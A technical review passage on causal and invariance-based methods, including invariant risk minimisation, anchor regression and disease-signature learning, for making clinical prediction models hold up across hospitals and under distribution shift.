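The aim is to predict Y in mice given a drug that changes both X1 and X3. Only X1 is then a stable input. What we can learn about this from the source data depends on how the sources differ. The table shows which subsets pass the test when samples are large.

| What differs among the sources | Accepted subsets | Inputs in all of them | Accepted subset that predicts best |
|---|---|---|---|
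| Nothing | All four | None | X1 and X3 |
| Mechanism of X3 | Empty; X1 | None | X1 |
| Mechanism of X1 | X1; X1 and X3 | X1 | X1 and X3 |
| Both mechanisms | X1 | X1 | X1 |

When only the mechanism of X3 differs, the data show that X3 is unreliable, but invariant causal prediction still returns no inputs. This is because Y has the same distribution at every source, so the empty subset, which uses no inputs, is also stable. With small samples, the same thing can happen even if X1 differs, because the test may fail to reject the empty subset. It can also happen when two inputs carry nearly the same information, since one accepted subset may contain only the first and another only the second, leaving no input common to both.

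The method also returns nothing if it rejects every subset. This can happen when Y's own mechanism differs among the sources or when an unrecorded variable influences both Y and its causes. (In the latter case it can also return an unsafe input, since the guarantee no longer applies.)

With unlimited data, adding sites can increase the number of causes the method identifies but never reduce it. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify every direct cause if each input is changed alone at some site, or if the noise in all the inputs changes by random amounts at a single second site. Ordinary hospitals may not differ in either of these ways. Kostin and colleagues report that in practice the method often identifies very few of the causes or none.

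An empty result is a reasonable answer for a biologist who wants to avoid naming a false cause. For prediction it is nearly useless.

### Choosing a subset that predicts well

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, keep the tests but replace the intersection of the accepted subsets with the one accepted subset that has the lowest error on held-out source data, as in the last column of the table. If the sources are identical, their method uses every input. It can also use effects of Y, because it only needs inputs with a stable relation to Y.

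If the chosen subset S is stable at the target too, predicting from S provably gives the lowest possible worst-case error over all such targets. For any such target, there is another with the same joint distribution of S and Y, but whose remaining inputs are noise unrelated to S or Y. At this second target, no model can do better than the best prediction from S, which has the same error at both targets. Using the other inputs therefore can't improve the worst case.

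Pooled training can still do better on average than the stable subset. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse an effect of Y whose strength varies from site to site. If the strength varies around zero, pooled training is never better on average. If it varies around a nonzero value, the stable subset is certain to do better on average only when the variation is large enough.

The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assumes that a relation that is stable among the sources will also be stable at the target. They acknowledge that source data cannot test this assumption, but believe that no useful result about unseen sites is possible without one like it. In the mouse example, the assumption fails if the sources differ only in X1, because both inputs together then pass the test and predict best, but the drug also changes X3.

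For example, let Y be X1 plus noise with variance 1, and let X3 be Y plus noise with variance 0.25. The best prediction from both inputs is 0.2 × X1 + 0.8 × X3, which has a mean squared error of 0.2 at the sources, compared with 1 for X1 alone. If the drug adds 3 to X3, the error of the model with both inputs rises to 5.96, while the error of the model with X1 alone stays at 1. The model with both inputs is still better if the drug adds less than about 1.1.

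Magliacane and colleagues call the error from a changed relation "transfer bias" and the error from leaving out useful inputs "incomplete information bias". They try to avoid the first by using unlabelled data from the target. A direct test of whether P(Y|X1) is the same there would require Y, which is missing, but other relations in the data can sometimes settle the question. Suppose the sources differ in some recorded respect C, such as the dose of another drug, and show the following:

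- C is associated with Y, but not once X1 is known.
- C gives no further information about X3 once Y is known.

The first finding rules out an unrecorded common cause of X1 and Y, because if there were one, conditioning on X1 would open a path from C to Y. The second rules out X3 as a cause of Y, because if X3 caused Y, conditioning on Y would open a path from C to X3. If the new drug does not act on Y directly, X1 must be a stable input. This argument also assumes that the independences among the variables at the sources still hold at the target.

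Their program automates such reasoning. It ranks subsets by their error at the sources, goes down the list until it can prove that one is stable, and makes no prediction if it finds none. It gave an answer for 121 of 200 simulated systems. Its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the shift, but it seemed to do worse when the target was very similar to the sources. On 1,000 small tasks built from real measurements of mice with deleted genes, it made no prediction in 170 and performed about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. With only about ten mice per deleted gene, these tasks were hard for any method that depends on detecting independence. The program could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

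A few labelled examples from the target make it possible to choose among candidate subsets more directly. Kostin and colleagues train one model on the source data for every candidate subset. They use half of the target labels to discard models that differ from a model trained only on target data by more than that model's sampling error could explain. If no models remain, they use the target-only model, which protects against negative transfer. Otherwise they use the other half of the labels to combine the remaining models, repeatedly dropping those that are too far from the combination.

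They prove that this works if the source sample is large enough, the inputs have not shifted too much, and the candidates' target errors differ by at least a constant times log(number of candidates)/(number of target labels). Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes twice as many labels, whereas ordinary cross-validation may need four times as many. No method can reliably identify the better candidate when the difference is much smaller than this threshold.

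### Learning stable features from raw data

Choosing among subsets of the inputs makes little sense for images. No single pixel causes a diagnosis or has a stable relation to it, so a stable input would have to be something like a shape, which a network must compute from many pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimisation to learn such features. The method is to find features Φ and a final predictor w that minimise total error across the sources, under the condition that no other final predictor based on Φ would do better at any one source. For squared error, the average of Y given Φ must then be the same at every source.

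Invariant risk minimisation sets a weaker condition than invariant causal prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause X1, an outcome Y equal to X1 plus noise, and an effect of Y equal to Y plus noise with a variance of 1. Both X1 and the noise in Y have a variance of 10 at one source and 20 at the other. Regressing Y on both inputs gives the effect a coefficient of 0.91 at the first source and 0.95 at the second. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 at both, but the residuals vary more at the second source. Invariant causal prediction would therefore reject X1, while invariant risk minimisation accepts it.

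Searching over features and final predictors together is difficult, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and treats the whole network f as the features. It minimises

Σ [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)² ]

where the sum runs over the source sites and R_e(f) is the average loss at site e. The slope shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss at that site. If so, the model is not the best one for the site, and it pays a penalty. The weight λ sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy.

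Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated invariant risk minimisation on coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that recognised every digit would score 75%. Each digit is red or green, and colour agrees with the label for 80% of images at one source, 90% at the other and only 10% at the target. A model that uses only colour therefore scores 85% on average at the sources and 10% at the target. Pooled training scored about 17% at the target, while invariant risk minimisation scored about 67%, not far below the ideal 75%.

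### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

The demonstration was influential, but the penalty in IRMv1 measures only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that IRMv1 can therefore accept unstable predictors even with unlimited data.

A simplified version of the digits makes the problem visible. Let shape, colour and label each be +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere, and colour agrees 80% of the time at one source and 90% at the other. The best stable prediction is 0.8 × shape, which has a mean squared error of 0.36. Now consider

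0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour

Multiplying this predictor's output by any number other than 1 increases its error at both sources, so its penalty is zero. Its average error at the sources is 0.27, so it scores better under IRMv1 than the stable prediction, however large λ is. At a target where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, its error is 0.76. The original condition would exclude this predictor, because the same output corresponds to a different average label at each source. In this simplified version, the loophole exists only if shape agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time, which may help explain why the original demonstration, which used 75%, succeeded.

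*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that even the original condition can fail if there are too few sites. In the paper's linear model, the number of sites must exceed the number of unstable features, because changes in those features can cancel out. Suppose two test results respond to a disease with strengths of 1 and 3 at one hospital and 3 and 1 at another. Their sum responds with a strength of 4 at both, so it looks stable, but at a third hospital the strengths might be 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Choosing among subsets of features avoids this error because the best way to combine the two results differs between the first two hospitals, so the method would reject the pair.

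The original paper's theorem for linear models similarly requires about d − r + d/r sources, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features the model keeps. With ten inputs and five features, that is seven sources. Arjovsky and colleagues consider this pessimistic because two sources were often enough in their experiments. They had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models.

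Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that uses stable features for inputs like those at the sources and behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data almost everywhere else. It nearly satisfies the condition because the condition applies only to source data, but it fails at targets that differ enough from the sources. This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training a network would find it.

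Practical experience has also been mixed. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another version of coloured digits, dividing the data into sites in two different ways. The method never beat pooled training, although a model that saw the digits in grey worked perfectly. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings for the original demonstration came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,000. Such settings would be hard to choose for a new problem, because validation on held-out images from the two sources favours models that use colour, which predicts better than shape at both, and setting aside a whole source would leave only one for training.

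The likely benefit of the invariance penalty also depends on the kind of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs three versions of the digits: one in which the label influences the colour, one in which label and colour share a source of noise, and one in which only P(X) changes. In the last version, P(Y|X) is the same everywhere, so with enough data pooled training learns the stable relation and the penalty adds nothing useful.

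Later methods still compare sites during training, and often use the coloured digits as a test, but they replace the penalty. *Fishr*, for instance, matches the variance of individual examples' gradients across sites. These methods still need training sites that differ in the right ways. Kostin and colleagues observe that pooled training frequently beats methods based on stable relations on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons: the available sites often do not identify the stable features, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly at the particular target.

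### Anchor regression

The methods above try to remove unstable inputs altogether, to protect against future shifts of any size. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) notes that this can be too conservative. Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), instead reduces the influence of these inputs according to how large a shift the developer wants to guard against.

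An anchor is a recorded variable that comes from outside the system and may shift it, such as the hospital or the year. If the anchors are site labels, the method chooses the coefficients of a linear model to minimise

average of (r − r̄)² + γ × average of r̄²

where r is a patient's residual and r̄ is the average residual at that patient's site. The first term measures errors within sites, and the second measures whether the model systematically predicts too high or too low at some sites. For other anchors, such as the year, r̄ is the best linear prediction of the residual from the anchor.

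With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the squared error, so the result is ordinary regression on the pooled data. Larger values penalise differences between sites more heavily. As γ grows without limit, the average residual at every site approaches zero, provided some set of coefficients can make all these averages zero. If several sets can, anchor regression approaches the one with the smallest remaining error. Instrumental-variable regression also requires these averages to be zero. It estimates causal effects using a variable, the instrument, that changes the inputs but influences Y only through them.

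The mouse example shows what happens in between. The variances are the same as before, X1 also has a variance of 1, and there are two equally large sources. X3 is 0.5 higher than it would otherwise be in one source and 0.5 lower in the other. The coefficient of X3 is then 1/(1.25 + 0.25γ), and the coefficient of X1 is 1 minus that. The last three columns give the mean squared error at targets where X3 shifts by 0.5, 2 or 5.

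| γ | Coefficient of X3 | Largest shift covered | Error at 0.5 | Error at 2 | Error at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 11.33 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 5.30 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.57 |
| No limit | 0 | Any | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A shift of v in X3 adds (coefficient × v)² to the error. At the sources the shift is 0.5, and the objective multiplies the added error by γ, so the objective equals the error at a shift of √γ × 0.5. Shifts up to that size are "covered", meaning that minimising the objective gives the lowest possible worst-case error over them. With γ = 16, the error cannot exceed 0.81 as long as X3 shifts by no more than 2, and no other linear model has a lower worst-case error over those shifts.

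Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version for linear systems. It covers targets that shift in the same directions as the sources differ, by up to √γ times as much. The limit on the error holds even if the site influences Y directly or acts through unrecorded variables, although there may then be no stable feature set to find, and the coefficients have no causal interpretation. Unlike invariant causal prediction, the method needs no search through feature subsets and always returns a usable model.

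The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the sources differ. If X3 did not shift between the sources, its coefficient would be 0.8 for every value of γ, and the model would not be protected against a drug that changed X3. The guarantee also does not cover changes in the strength of a relation, such as a doubling of Y's effect on X3. For nonlinear relations, Christiansen and colleagues show that targets with inputs outside the range of the training data require strong assumptions about the shape of the relation, for example that it continues in a straight line.

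The developer must still choose γ, and cannot tell from source data alone how large the shift at a future hospital will be. One can leave out each source in turn and see which γ works best on it, but this only tests shifts of the size found among the sources. A developer who expects the next hospital to differ about twice as much as the existing ones could set γ to 4. In the mouse example, this would raise the error from 0.33 to 0.41 at a hospital like the sources and lower it from 0.67 to 0.56 at one with twice their shift.

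## Inputs that describe underlying mechanisms

The causal methods described so far predict from recorded variables, or from features that a network computes from them, and try to drop or shrink whatever changes between sites. Lasko and colleagues expect this to leave very little of a health record, so they would instead use the unstable variables to estimate the underlying causes and effects of disease. The resulting mechanism-level representation describes a patient by those estimates instead of the raw recorded values.

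One reason to keep the unstable variables is that doctors use such information too. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, as well as what the film shows. A powerful model can similarly learn what it means when a lab test is done on a weekend or ordered by a particular doctor.

### The disease and the record of it

Lasko and colleagues draw a causal graph that starts with the chain C → Z → E, where Z is the core problem, C its causes and E its effects. In a heart attack, Z is the sudden death of heart muscle. C includes narrowed arteries and a blood clot, and E includes chest pain and the release of cardiac enzymes into the blood. The outcome Y that the model predicts depends on Z. Doctors cannot observe most of these variables directly. The hospital has only a set of observations O, such as lab results, images, prescriptions and billing codes.

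In this graph, the site affects how common the causes are, because diet, genes and exposure to medication differ between populations. It also affects the record through instruments, staff, financial incentives and a set of decisions S about what to observe and when. Those decisions also depend on the patient, since doctors often order a test because they suspect an abnormal result. The recorded results therefore differ systematically from those that untested patients would have had.

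Lasko and colleagues conclude that Z and Y are independent of the site given C and E, which follows from the separation rule. The site influences the disease only through C, and conditioning on C blocks that path. Every other path from the site runs through the record and reaches the disease through C or E, which the model conditions on. An ordinary model conditions on O instead, which doesn't block the site's influence.

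The conclusion requires that the site does not change how the disease produces its effects, and both screening and treatment can violate this condition. In Butler and colleagues' lung cancer example, wider screening catches cancers earlier, so patients really have lost less weight, and even perfect measurement would not make weight loss a stable input. Similarly, a hospital that gives antibiotics early changes the course of an infection as well as the record of it. *From Signals to Causes* (2026), a proposal for separating the sources of variation in clinical data, lists prior treatment and screening history separately from measurement because they alter how the disease presents. One could add treatment and disease stage to C and E, but that would mean estimating more variables. Y must also depend on Z in the same way everywhere, which is doubtful if Y is a billing code.

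### One model for the process, one for the disease

The proposal divides the predictor into two parts. The process model estimates C and E from the record, and each site trains its own. The disease model predicts Z and Y from those estimates, and all sites share it. They could train it together on estimates pooled from many hospitals.

Suppose one hospital measures lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, in every emergency patient, while another measures it only when a doctor is worried. A missing result means little at the first hospital, but at the second it suggests that someone thought the patient looked stable. Each hospital's process model learns how to interpret a missing result there and passes an estimate of the patient's oxygen supply to the disease model, whose inputs don't include whether the test was ordered.

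In 2024, Lasko and colleagues knew of no implementation of this strategy, but they described two promising first steps, one using eye scans and the other using health records.

### Retinal scans from a new scanner

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) used three-dimensional retinal scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its system recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. A first network turns the scan into a tissue map, which assigns each point to one of 15 classes of anatomy, disease or image artefact. A second network makes the recommendation from the map alone. In the terms above, the first network is the process model and the second is the disease model.

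The researchers trained the first network on 877 scans, with the tissues outlined by people on about three of each scan's 128 slices. They trained the second on maps of 14,884 scans for which the correct referral was known. On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong recommendation 5.5% of the time, about as often as the two best of eight human experts, who also saw only the scans.

They then tried scans from another manufacturer's device, which look quite different, and the error rate on 116 patients was 46.6%. The first network had wrongly labelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as additional layers of the retina. The researchers outlined tissues on 152 scans from the new device, retrained the first network on old and new scans together, and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 1%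 to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

A smaller trial with a third manufacturer's device had a lower initial error rate and a smaller improvement. The original system was wrong about 10 of 61 scans (16.4%), and after retraining with six outlined scans it was wrong about 6 (9.8%).

The method needed no additional referral labels for the new device, and these labels are particularly laborious to produce. To establish the correct referral for a patient, the researchers had to search later clinical records for the final diagnosis, whereas someone can outline tissue on the day of the scan. Using the tissue map did not seem to reduce accuracy, since a single network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5% on the original device.

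This is good evidence that a mechanism-level representation can absorb a change of scanner. It is weaker evidence about a change of hospital, because all the scans came from Moorfields sites, where patients and clinical practice probably differed much less than they would between unrelated hospitals. The task was also unusually well suited to this approach, because specialists already knew which underlying variables mattered and could see them well enough to draw them. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that a map with one label per point may leave out information that other diagnoses need.

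### Disease signatures in health records

Nobody can mark the causes of disease in a billing history by hand, so researchers have to use algorithms to find them. *Computational Phenotype Discovery via Probabilistic Independence* (Lasko and Mesa, 2019) starts from the hypothesis that distinct disease processes operate independently and therefore leave statistically independent patterns in health records.

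They took 30,000 records of patients with signs of liver disease from Vanderbilt University's hospital. Because tests and diagnoses occur at irregular times, they converted each into a continuous curve. For a lab test, the curve joins up the results, and for a billing code, it shows how often the code occurs. They then read off all 2,314 curves at random dates, which gave 180,369 snapshots of patients. Independent component analysis (ICA) decomposed the snapshots as

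X = A S

where X contains the recorded values, each row of S shows how strongly one underlying source is present in each snapshot, and each column of A is that source's signature, the pattern it leaves across all the recorded variables. The algorithm chooses A and S to make the sources as independent of each other as possible.

It produced 500 signatures, and a clinical expert recognised 80–90% of them as specific diseases, including early and late stages of the same liver disease. A model that used the sources as inputs predicted whether a liver cancer code would appear exactly ten years later, with an AUROC of 0.76, though only 197 of its 40,398 examples were positive. Its most important inputs matched the known risk factors for liver cancer in the United States, and also matched the leading causes of liver transplant in the correct order. The later account by Lasko and colleagues differs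 from the original, describing 2,000 signatures and a prediction of liver transplant.

In *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*, Lasko, Stead and colleagues (2025) learned 2,000 sources from 9,195 variables in 269,099 Vanderbilt records. They used the sources to predict which patients with a lung nodule would be diagnosed with cancer within three years. The AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.738 for a model trained on the recorded variables, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). The sources that drove the predictions covered 92% of the causes of malignant nodules in a reference list, but only 30% of the causes of benign ones.

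These results make it plausible that many signatures correspond to real diseases, but they provide little evidence about transfer, because training and test patients came from the same medical centre. The sources may also reflect local practice. Most of the known causes split into several signatures according to the course of the disease or the treatment, and treatment regimens depend partly on the hospital. ICA separates sources by their statistical independence and cannot distinguish a disease from a local habit. If a department's coding style varies independently of its patients' illnesses, ICA could return that style as a source.

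### What the root-cause theorem proves

Lasko and colleagues also cite a theoretical result in support of the signatures, from *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (Strobl and Lasko, 2022). Strobl and Lasko model each variable as a function of its direct causes plus an error term, which represents everything that enters the system at that variable. A variable is a root cause of a patient's disease if its error term raises the patient's predicted risk.

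For example, let kidney damage raise blood pressure and blood pressure raise the risk of a disease, with both variables measured from their averages:

blood pressure = 0.5 × kidney damage + error, and log-odds of disease = blood pressure + constant

Two patients each have a blood pressure of 2, so they run the same risk. The first has a kidney damage score of 4, which accounts for all of the raised pressure, so the error term for blood pressure is 0 and kidney damage is the root cause. The second has a kidney damage score of 0, so the error term is 2 and the root cause is something that acts directly on blood pressure. A model that predicts from blood pressure alone would treat the two patients identically.

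The algorithm extracts the error terms from the data, fits a logistic regression of the diagnosis on them, and multiplies each patient's error terms by the regression coefficients. The theorem states that these products are the correct contributions to the log-odds as the sample grows without limit, and that a product is positive exactly when the variable is a root cause for that patient. It requires all of the following:

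- The relations among the variables are linear and contain no loops.
- The error terms are independent of each other, and at most one is normally distributed.
- The diagnosis affects none of the recorded variables, and its log-odds are a linear function of its direct causes.

Health records seem likely to violate several of these conditions. For example, a diagnosis changes which drugs a patient takes and which tests follow, which violates the conditions unless the analyst uses only data from before the diagnosis. The assumption of independent errors rules out unrecorded common causes. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) relaxes the assumptions to allow errors whose spread varies, and *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2022) allows unrecorded variables, although its algorithm then recovers the error terms only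 in part. The 2022 theorem does not cover differences between sites, so even where its conditions hold, a hospital would need to know that the disease responds to the same root causes in the same way elsewhere.

### When latent causes can be recovered

The condition about normal distributions may look like a technicality, but without it the answer is not in the data. Suppose that two sources, s1 and s2, determine two blood tests:

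test 1 = s1 + s2, and test 2 = s1 − s2

If both sources are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the two tests are also independent of each other, and no amount of data can distinguish them from the sources. Suppose instead that each source is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Test 1 is then 2, 0 or −2, and whenever it is 2 or −2, test 2 must be 0. The tests depend on each other, so they cannot be the sources. ICA can use this dependence to find s1 and s2, though not their order, sign or scale.

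An intervention can help even when the sources are normally distributed. If a drug doubles the variance of s1 and leaves s2 unchanged, the two tests become correlated in treated patients. s1 and s2 are then the only two combinations of the tests that are uncorrelated both with and without the drug. Data from a second hospital whose patients vary more in s1 would work just as well if its tests responded to the sources in exactly the same way. Different instruments or ordering habits would violate this condition, and a process model is supposed to handle those differences. In an experiment, however, researchers can keep the measurement process the same and know which cause they changed.

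All this assumes that the sources add up linearly. Lasko, Stead and colleagues note that if the sources can combine in any way and have any distribution, they cannot be identified from observations alone, so a further assumption is needed.

Selective testing also makes clinical data hard to interpret. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, ask whether an analyst can separate a patient's physiology from the care process that recorded it. If doctors order a lactate test because they suspect it is high, the data do not show how lactate is distributed among untested patients. Analysts often enter a code such as −1 for a test that never took place, but the lactate column then reveals the doctor's decision not to test. Lasko and Mesa instead entered the population median for tests absent from a record, but a lactate curve that stays exactly at the median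 for years reveals that decision almost as clearly.

### How estimation errors let the site back in

The independence of Y and site holds for the true C and E, but the disease model receives estimates of them. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge that information about the site can leak through estimates that are not accurate enough. They expect a record with enough variables to allow acceptable accuracy.

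An example shows how accurate the process model may need to be. Suppose that 20% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B are in a dangerous state. At both hospitals, 40% of patients in that state die, compared with 5% of the others. The process model classifies the same share of patients correctly in both groups and at both hospitals.

| Classified correctly | Hospital | Flagged patients truly in danger | Deaths among flagged patients |
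|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A | 69% | 29% |
| 90% | B | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | A | 96% | 39% |
| 99% | B | 99% | 40% |

If the estimates are 90% accurate, a disease model trained on hospital A's estimates would put the risk of hospital B's flagged patients about 7 percentage points too low, even though the disease behaves identically at both hospitals. Shahin and colleagues give an example with a gap of 9.6 points. They point out that a summary of limited size always loses some information about a richer state, so the gap can be small but is unlikely to disappear.

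Part of the remedy is to pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no estimates. If hospital A's process model reports a 69% chance of danger for a flagged patient and hospital B's reports 90%, the shared risks of 40% and 5% give the correct 29% and 37%. De Fauw and colleagues did something similar by running five versions of the first network, so that the second could take ambiguous regions of a scan into account. However, each process model must be well calibrated at its own hospital, which requires knowing how common the state is there. The 40% and 5% must also come from patients with a confirmed state, because learning them from the estimates would pull the two risks towards each other.

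The leak also makes it harder to check whether the disease model is universal. An analyst who sees only flags, hospitals and deaths could also explain the table's first two rows by assuming that the flags are perfect and the dangerous state kills more people at hospital B. Shahin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the disease behaves the same everywhere but estimation errors create a gap between sites, another model in which the disease behaves differently produces exactly the same data. The absence of a gap does not establish whether the disease behaves the same everywhere either.

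Better measurement can resolve it. One test is enough if it fully captures the part of the patient's state that matters for the outcome and is performed the same way at every site. If the state has only two values, two imperfect tests with independent errors are enough, provided the sites differ in their mix of patients. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, so their frequencies give three independent numbers per site. Two sites give six, which matches the number of unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence at each site. This count assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity at both sites.

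### Erasing the site instead

Another approach is to try to remove every trace of local habits instead of using them to interpret the record. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, similarly assume that a patient's physiology and the hospital's practice together produce the record but only physiology affects the outcome. They train a single network for all hospitals with two penalties. The first, adversarial alignment, discourages features that let a classifier identify the hospital. The second discourages features for which each hospital would need a different final predictor.

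They tested this by training models on data from three hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours, then evaluating them on a fourth system.

| Model, tested on the fourth hospital system | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Without the site classifier | 0.831 | – |
| Without the penalty on different predictors | 0.834 | – |
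| Both penalties | 0.842 | 0.039 |

The full method raised the AUROC by 2.3 points and reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk, by 29%. It did not reduce accuracy at the training hospitals, where its AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.865 for ordinary training. These are useful gains for a method that needs no data from the new hospital, but they come from a single unnamed held-out hospital system, and the reported scores have no confidence intervals.

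The network did not remove all information about the hospital from its features. A simple classifier could still identify the hospital from them 39.7% of the time, down from 72.1% with ordinary training. If it was choosing among three hospitals of equal size, guessing would be right 33% of the time. A more flexible classifier might have done better.

The two penalties also conflict. Zhang and Li want features that are independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome. But their site classifier is not given the outcome, so it pushes towards features with the same overall distribution at every hospital. The other penalty pushes towards the same relation between features and outcome at every hospital. Both can succeed completely only if the outcome is equally common at every hospital, so the prevalence objection to alignment applies here too.

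Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that the right condition depends on the causal structure, and that imposing the wrong one discards useful information. They distinguish three cases:

| Structure | What should not depend on the site |
|---|---|
| The outcome causes the inputs | The features, among patients with the same outcome |
| The inputs cause the outcome, and an unrecorded variable influences the inputs | The outcome, among patients with the same features |
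| An unrecorded variable influences both the outcome and some of its effects | The features overall |

During training, their method measures how badly the features violate each condition and gradually concentrates on the one that the network can satisfy while still predicting well. They prove that this identifies the structure if, among other assumptions, the training sites differ in P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). The method recovered the true structure on artificial data and did well on coloured digits and three standard image collections. Hospital data may be harder because the method assumes one structure for the whole dataset, whereas symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs each follow a different structure in the paper's own clinical example. The method also looks for features that satisfy an independence condition, and these need not be the underlying causes.

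### Retraining one part or the whole

Lasko and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. If every hospital has to retrain its process model anyway, it could instead retrain the whole model or fine-tune a shared one on local data. They accept that this can be practical and effective, but reply that a separate disease model would contain medical knowledge that institutions can share, and that comparing process models could show how care differs between hospitals and where it is inefficient. These are good reasons for separating the disease model from the process model, but they do not imply that predictions would be more accurate.

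The retinal scans show a more practical reason to retrain only one part of a system. This is worthwhile when labels for that part, such as outlines of tissue, are much easier to collect than outcomes. It also protects what the disease model has learned from thousands of patients, which fine-tuning on a small local sample can damage. The advantage shrinks if a hospital already has plenty of local outcomes or if nobody can label the intermediate variables.

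ICA needs no labels, but if each hospital ran it separately, their sources would have to be matched before the hospitals could share a disease model. Each analysis would return its sources in an arbitrary order and scale, so source 17 at one hospital might correspond to source 340 at another. The natural way to match them is to compare signatures, but these would differ most where the hospitals' practices differ most. Rescaling every source to the same spread, as Lasko, Stead and colleagues did within their one centre, would also hide a real difference if a disease varied more in severity at one of the hospitals. A single decomposition of all the hospitals' records would avoid the matching, but it would assume that a disease leaves the same signature everywhere.

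A fair test would compare a retrained process model and shared disease model with one fully fine-tuned network, giving both designs the same few hundred local patients at several new hospitals. There still seems to be no published test of this kind on health records.

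## What the causal methods assume and what data can check

The guarantees in the last three sections hold only under certain conditions, most of which concern a target hospital that the developer may never have seen. Records from the source hospitals, unlabelled target records and labelled target records could each show that a condition is false. Developers often have only the source records, which can expose the fewest false conditions.

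### Which mechanisms change

Causal methods assume that mechanisms can change separately, so a site may have a different P(variable | its direct causes) for one variable while the rest stay the same. This is doubtful where people react to what they observe. If a hospital gets a more effective antibiotic, the recovery mechanism changes, and the prescribing mechanism probably changes too because doctors prescribe the drug more often. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that assuming independent mechanisms is equivalent to assuming that no such decision-makers helped to produce the data. The error does little harm if the developer expects the reaction and puts both variables in the shift set. Records from several sources can show that two mechanisms tend to change together. Unlabelled records from the target may be enough to compare prescribing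 habits, but if recovery is the outcome, comparing its mechanism requires labels.

The outcome's mechanism, P(Y | direct causes of Y), must be the same at source and target. Butler and colleagues mention a case in which it probably was not. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and doctors recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. If a model predicts recorded pneumonia diagnoses from age and smoking, the same inputs would have meant a higher risk in March 2020 than a year earlier. Labelled records from March would reveal this, but unlabelled records would not, because age and smoking habits need not have changed. Data from several sources can show that the mechanism varies among them, but not that it will be the same elsewhere.

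Graph-based methods also require the developer to know the shift set, which must include every variable whose mechanism differs at the target. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, show how easily a developer could get this set wrong. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to 13. In their graph, age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photograph. For each variable, they weighted the two datasets so that its direct causes had the same distribution in both, then tested whether the variable's own distribution still differed.

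Every part of the graph had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, three of 27 conditions differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same condition and demographics. A developer who planned only for a different camera would have missed the first two changes. Detecting the age difference requires only unlabelled target records, but detecting the other two requires diagnoses. The results also depend on the graph. Symptoms and medical history were missing from the Colombian data, so a difference in either could look like a direct effect of the site on the diagnosis.

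### Hidden causes and effects that cancel

If an unrecorded variable influences both the outcome and an input, the graph must include it. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an example in which hospital departments differ in how likely their patients are to have pneumonia and in the style of their chest X-rays, such as orientation and text. If nobody records the department, a model can use the style as a clue to the department, but the clue becomes misleading when a department changes its protocol.

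Independence tests on source data can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause, as in the mouse example. The tests cannot do this if the records contain only X and Y, because an arrow from X to Y and a hidden cause of both can produce the same association. Labelled target records can show that P(Y|S) has changed, but a hidden cause is only one possible explanation. Collecting more variables helps up to a point. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) found that region, size and teaching status did not account for all the differences among US intensive care units. The database used in the study did not record patient load, budgets or local social conditions.

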